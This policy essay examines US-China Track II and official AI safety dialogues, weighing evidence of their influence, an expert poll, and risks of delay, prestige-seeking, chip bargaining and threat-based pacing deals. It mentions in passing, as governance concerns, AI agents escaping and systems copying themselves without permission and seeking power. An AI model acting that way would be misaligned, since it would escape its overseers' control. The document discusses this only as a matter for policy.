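Unofficial participants can also reach agreements on subjects that divide their governments. In October 2025 former officials and experts discussed semiconductors and other subjects in Beijing, at the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. They produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The two governments were still arguing about semiconductors a year later.

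### How Track II is supposed to reach policy

Hass, the former official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that he had often heard scepticism about Track II, in government and since leaving it. One of the fullest answers to the sceptics is Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, has made or advised on grants to several such dialogues, including $100,000 for the Brookings one. It therefore has a reason to believe in them, but it is frank about the weak points.

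In this account, participants carry ideas and information from the meeting to the government. Suppose a Chinese scientist tells an American professor over dinner that a ministry is worried about escaped AI agents. The professor, who used to work at the State Department, repeats this to a former colleague. Government analysts check it against other evidence, and an American diplomat raises the subject at the next official meeting. Officials can also ask a participant to float a proposal that would be embarrassing if the other side formally rejected it.

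An American participant in talks on AI and biology told the news site DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to get a message across and a spy's report might deliver it faster.

Founders Pledge thinks the strongest argument for Track II talks is that they can draw leaders' attention to a neglected danger, especially in a centralised state, where a few powerful people can change policy. It cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that Soviet scientists with foreign contacts sometimes prevailed over the military because they had the general secretary's support. Founders Pledge admits that it is uncertain whether this would work in China. Xi is certainly powerful enough to overrule a ministry, but scientists would need access to him to persuade him to do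 so.

In one of its two fairly specific examples, Soviet officials in the early 1960s objected to American inspectors visiting their territory to check for secret nuclear tests. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences suggested sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes", instead. Negotiators never used the idea, but two senior American officials credited it with helping to move forward the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

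The other example is the war scare of 2020, when American officials used the military telephone link to reassure China. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had first passed on their fear of an attack through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues. If so, unofficial talks helped bring about an important call. The account comes from one anonymous person, though, and Chinese officials already wanted to send the warning. The dialogues would be less useful when officials have nothing they want to say.

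### Why influence is hard to prove

The International Dialogues on AI Safety show how hard it is to prove that a dialogue caused anything. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a red line against AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Six months later, China's first AI safety framework included a warning that AI might copy itself and seek power. The meeting may have influenced the experts who drafted the framework, but they could also have read about self-copying AI in published research, as the scientists at the meeting had.

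It is also unclear whether the dialogues change the views of the people who take part. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists Andrew Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. He later became a leading figure in China's AI safety association. The dialogues may have helped persuade him that China needed one, but the organisers may have invited him because he already cared about the subject and had influence in Beijing.

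A researcher could learn more by comparing drafts of the framework from before and after the meeting, or by asking the people who wrote it where they got the idea. Evangelista was able to do something similar for Pugwash because many Soviet participants later spoke openly. Nobody is likely to get the same access in Beijing soon.

Statistics don't settle whether talks work either. Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when combined with unofficial efforts as it was alone. But mediators may be more willing to add unofficial talks when a conflict already looks solvable, in which case the extra talks would seem effective even if they did nothing. Founders Pledge calls Böhmelt's finding weak evidence, and says its own report only partly confirms its theories about how dialogues work.

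### What 13 experts thought

In a small poll of September 2026, Kimmel asked seven former officials and six people from AI safety and Track II work about the future rather than the past. The officials, all professional contacts of his, had taken part in dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. He found the other six partly through referrals. Both groups scored 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some of the topics came from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues.

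Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. They differed mainly over whether it would work. The officials were hopeful only about cooperation on nuclear risk and on fixing open-source software. Biosecurity controls on models and nuclear risk were also among the leading topics when Kimmel combined the two scores.

With only seven officials, the ranking could easily have come out differently. If one official had given a topic a 5 instead of a 2, its average would have risen by 0.4. Suppose the officials' ratings of a topic typically differed from their average by about one point. Even if Kimmel had picked the seven at random, the average would have had a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so a topic that scored 3.2 might have scored anything from 2.3 to 4.1 among such officials generally. The poll therefore can't reliably show that open-source software is a more promising subject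 than, say, red lines.

The gap between the groups is better evidence, because the AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. But the same 13 people rated all the topics, and someone hopeful about one is probably hopeful about the others, so this is far from 12 independent confirmations. The officials may know something about Chinese negotiators that AI researchers don't. They may also be tired of such talks after years of bad ones, and people who organise dialogues have their own reasons to think that dialogues work.

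The poll is most useful as evidence against the claim that people support talks because they are naive. At least some people who took part in failed negotiations with Beijing still think the subjects are worth discussing, though Kimmel's contacts may be friendlier to diplomacy than other former officials.

### Talks as delay

Kimmel concedes to the hawks that China has an incentive to give up very little in direct talks, and that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which is "almost certainly" what Beijing wants in some areas. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue gives them something to announce after an otherwise bad-tempered summit and a way to put off binding rules.

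Delay is a serious problem only if somebody would otherwise have acted. In September 2026 the talks were not holding up any American limit on AI training. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". A dialogue can prolong this excuse, because each government can say it is waiting to hear what the other will do. This should worry people who want AI to slow down more than those who want America to win.

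The talks were slow to start. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said they could start within four to eight weeks, AI Safety in China reported, but they didn't start until September, about four months after the summit. One missed date doesn't show that Beijing is stalling, since American officials also had to decide who would attend and what to say. Asia Society warned that, without agencies able to do the work, the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process".

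Outsiders can't easily tell whether a ministry is slow or dishonest, but small tasks with deadlines would help. For example, China could agree to name the office that will receive incident notices by the end of January. Such tasks require no concession, so if China kept missing the deadlines, the critics' explanation would become much more plausible. Repeated missed deadlines would count against the United States in the same way.

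### Talks as prestige

Talks with Washington give Beijing status, because they present China as one of the two countries that matter in AI. Kimmel accepts that China may want to look like a "responsible power". Defenders can reply that China already has the world's second-strongest AI industry, so a meeting mostly confirms what everybody knows. China could also seek status elsewhere if Washington refused to meet. In July 2026 Xi spoke at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up without the United States.

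A country's concern for prestige can occasionally benefit the other side. Founders Pledge suggests that if one country's experts keep bringing long research reports to talks and the other's bring none, the second group may start its own research to avoid embarrassment. Something like this may have happened when China set up its AI safety association, although a country can often look responsible by creating a nominal organization and sending delegates, without doing much research.

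The charge is strongest when the two sides exchange nothing but prestige. A summit that ends in a vague promise requires nothing of Beijing and lets both leaders claim to be managing the danger. Ordinary meetings between engineers carry little prestige, which is a modest argument for holding more of them and fewer summits.

### Talks as a price for chips

In Geneva, Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. If Beijing agrees to discuss safety only because it hopes to get better chips, the Americans might eventually give it some to keep the talks going.

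Sheehan replies that an AI dialogue must not become a place where China offers to do more on safety in return for looser controls. If that is all Chinese officials want, he writes, "we should walk away". He argues that safety is a complicated, changing problem that requires a sustained desire to solve it, so a government that works on it only as a concession will do the work badly.

A chips-for-safety deal would also be lopsided. China could promise to test its models more carefully and drop the promise a week later, and the Americans might not notice. Chinese companies could still use the chips for years after the deal broke down.

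Walking out of the talks because China raises chips would be difficult in practice. Chinese officials could complain about chips for an hour and then usefully discuss biological weapons for another, so leaving during the first hour would make little sense. The officials who arranged the talks would also have to admit publicly that they had failed, possibly just before a presidential summit. A more practical rule would be to refuse to discuss chips in the AI talks, and to leave only if China made progress on safety conditional on concessions on chips.

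Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them. This separation may be difficult in practice, because the officials who discuss AI also negotiate trade. A Chinese negotiator who can't bring up chips in the AI talks may be able to raise them with the same people in the trade talks.

Even so, there is little evidence that China has obtained chips this way. The largest recent concessions came when there were no official AI talks. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain advanced chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. That December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. Singer noted that Trump didn't seem to have received anything from China in return. American companies and Trump, who likes deals, evidently loosened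 the controls without help from AI safety researchers.

The H200 may no longer be much of an incentive. Bessent said in November 2026 that it was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few as the country tried to build its own supply.

### Threatening China into a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose openly using economic pressure to get a pacing deal, in which the United States and China both slow their AI development. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get one that binds both countries. The obvious way to do this is to tighten limits on chips and computing power.

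This seems opposed to Sheehan's advice because the two proposals have different aims. Sheehan wants engineers to compare methods, which depends on their being curious about how a model escapes, and threats can't make them curious. Goldstein and Salib want China to stop doing something, which threats can sometimes achieve if the Americans can tell whether China has stopped.

A threat works only if Beijing believes that its answer will make a difference. Suppose a pacing deal would cost China *d* and throttling would cost it *t*. Let *q* be the chance that the United States throttles China if it refuses the deal, and *r* the chance that it does so even if China accepts. China is better off accepting only if

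(*q* − *r*) × *t* > *d*

Suppose *t* is 100, *d* is 30 and *q* is 80%. If *r* is 10%, accepting spares China an expected loss of 70 but imposes a loss of 30, so it should accept. If *r* is 60%, accepting spares it only 20, so it should refuse even though the threat is just as severe. Goldstein and Salib insist on a mutual deal because one that locked China into second place would raise *d*.

The inequality shows where their plan conflicts with McGuire's. He would tighten controls whatever China says, to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. But if the United States applies maximum pressure with or without a deal, *q* and *r* are nearly equal and China gains little by agreeing. For the threat to work, the United States would have to promise to relax the pressure after a deal, and China would have to believe the promise.

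Beijing has little reason to expect that its conduct on AI safety will affect US trade and chip policy. Washington sold China better chips in late 2025 and tightened the rules in late 2026, but it did not publicly link either decision to anything China had done about AI safety. China can also retaliate. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the two countries rapidly escalated their trade and technology restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to undo them. The more a trade war would hurt Americans, the less likely Beijing is to believe that Washington would start one over AI.

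A threat could also reinforce some Chinese strategists' distrust of arms control. McGuire writes that leading military strategists in China believe Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An official who thinks this way would see a deal made under threat as the start of a similar decline for China. He might still sign it if the alternative were bad enough, but he would have a strong reason to cheat.

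### Engagement alongside export controls

Critics of engagement often fear that the United States will soften its controls to protect the talks, while some defenders fear that the controls will ruin the talks. In July 2026, analysts quoted in *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) warned that new technology curbs and tariffs might sour Trump's coming meeting with Xi.

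So far, talks and technology controls have coexisted. In December 2024, about two weeks after the nuclear statement, the Biden administration tightened its controls on memory chips and chip-making equipment. In November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States introduced a rule that stopped Chinese developers from freely renting American computing power in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls it the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. Xi still met Trump, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug.

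Rhodium Group adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, so Bessent's department was preparing major new controls on China while he led the AI talks with it. This makes it hard to believe that the talks had made him soft on China. However, a scandal linking Nvidia to a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers had also made it politically easier to act.

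The critics have one good example of the behaviour they predict. CNAS reported in January 2026 that the administration had refrained from imposing new export controls, or sanctions for Chinese cyber-espionage, because it feared upsetting the trade truce with Beijing. There were no official AI talks to protect, but the case shows that an American government will sometimes hold back to preserve good relations. It could do the same for an AI dialogue if it came to value one as much as it valued the truce.

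Rhodium Group's estimates suggest how much of its computing advantage the United States might lose through such restraint. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington takes a more transactional approach, the American total peaks at 7 times the Chinese one in 2027. If it enforces its controls strictly and stops selling the H200, the ratio reaches 12 in the same year. The later effect depends heavily on China's own factories. By 2030 the ratio would be between 3 and 5 under the transactional approach and between 5 and 17 under strict enforcement, so in some circumstances the choice would make little difference.

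If a dialogue persuaded Washington to delay enforcement for a year, it could lose a large part of its advantage in computing power, which is far more than anyone is likely to give away in a discussion of incident forms. This estimate rests on scenarios, and more computing power doesn't necessarily mean better AI.

Some people who want AI to slow down, including Amodei, see export controls as part of the plan. Kimmel warns that Beijing may regard proposals for a deal as a covert way to contain China, and each new chip rule makes that easier to believe. Officials have shown that they can hold talks and maintain controls at the same time, but the controls probably make modest exchanges a little harder and an agreement to slow down much harder, unless Washington is willing to negotiate over the controls.

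### What failure would cost

Engagement costs very little money. Founders Pledge estimates that a dialogue session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. If all 12 dialogues that Concordia counted met twice a year at the higher price, they would cost about $7 million a year in total.

Other harms are harder to estimate. In their guide for organisers, *International AI Safety Dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) gave as much attention to preventing harm as to running a good meeting. Founders Pledge mentions false information as one danger. A Chinese participant might exaggerate what his country's AI can do, and Americans who believed him might race harder. Unofficial talks can also get in the way of official ones if the participants seem to speak for a government that hasn't authorised them.

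A failed official round can make the next one harder to arrange. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that the two governments agreed to hold another round after Geneva, but more than two years passed before they did. McGuire still cites Geneva as evidence of Chinese bad faith. Defenders who push for a quick meeting without technical experts or an agreed agenda may therefore be using up a chance that is hard to get again.

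Failed talks can also be informative. If the United States proposes a narrow discussion of biological weapons and China will talk only about computer chips, American officials will have learned something about Beijing's priorities for little money and a few days' work. They lose this benefit if they won't admit that the talks have failed. A president who wrongly believes that Beijing will answer an incident channel is worse off than one who knows he has no working channel.
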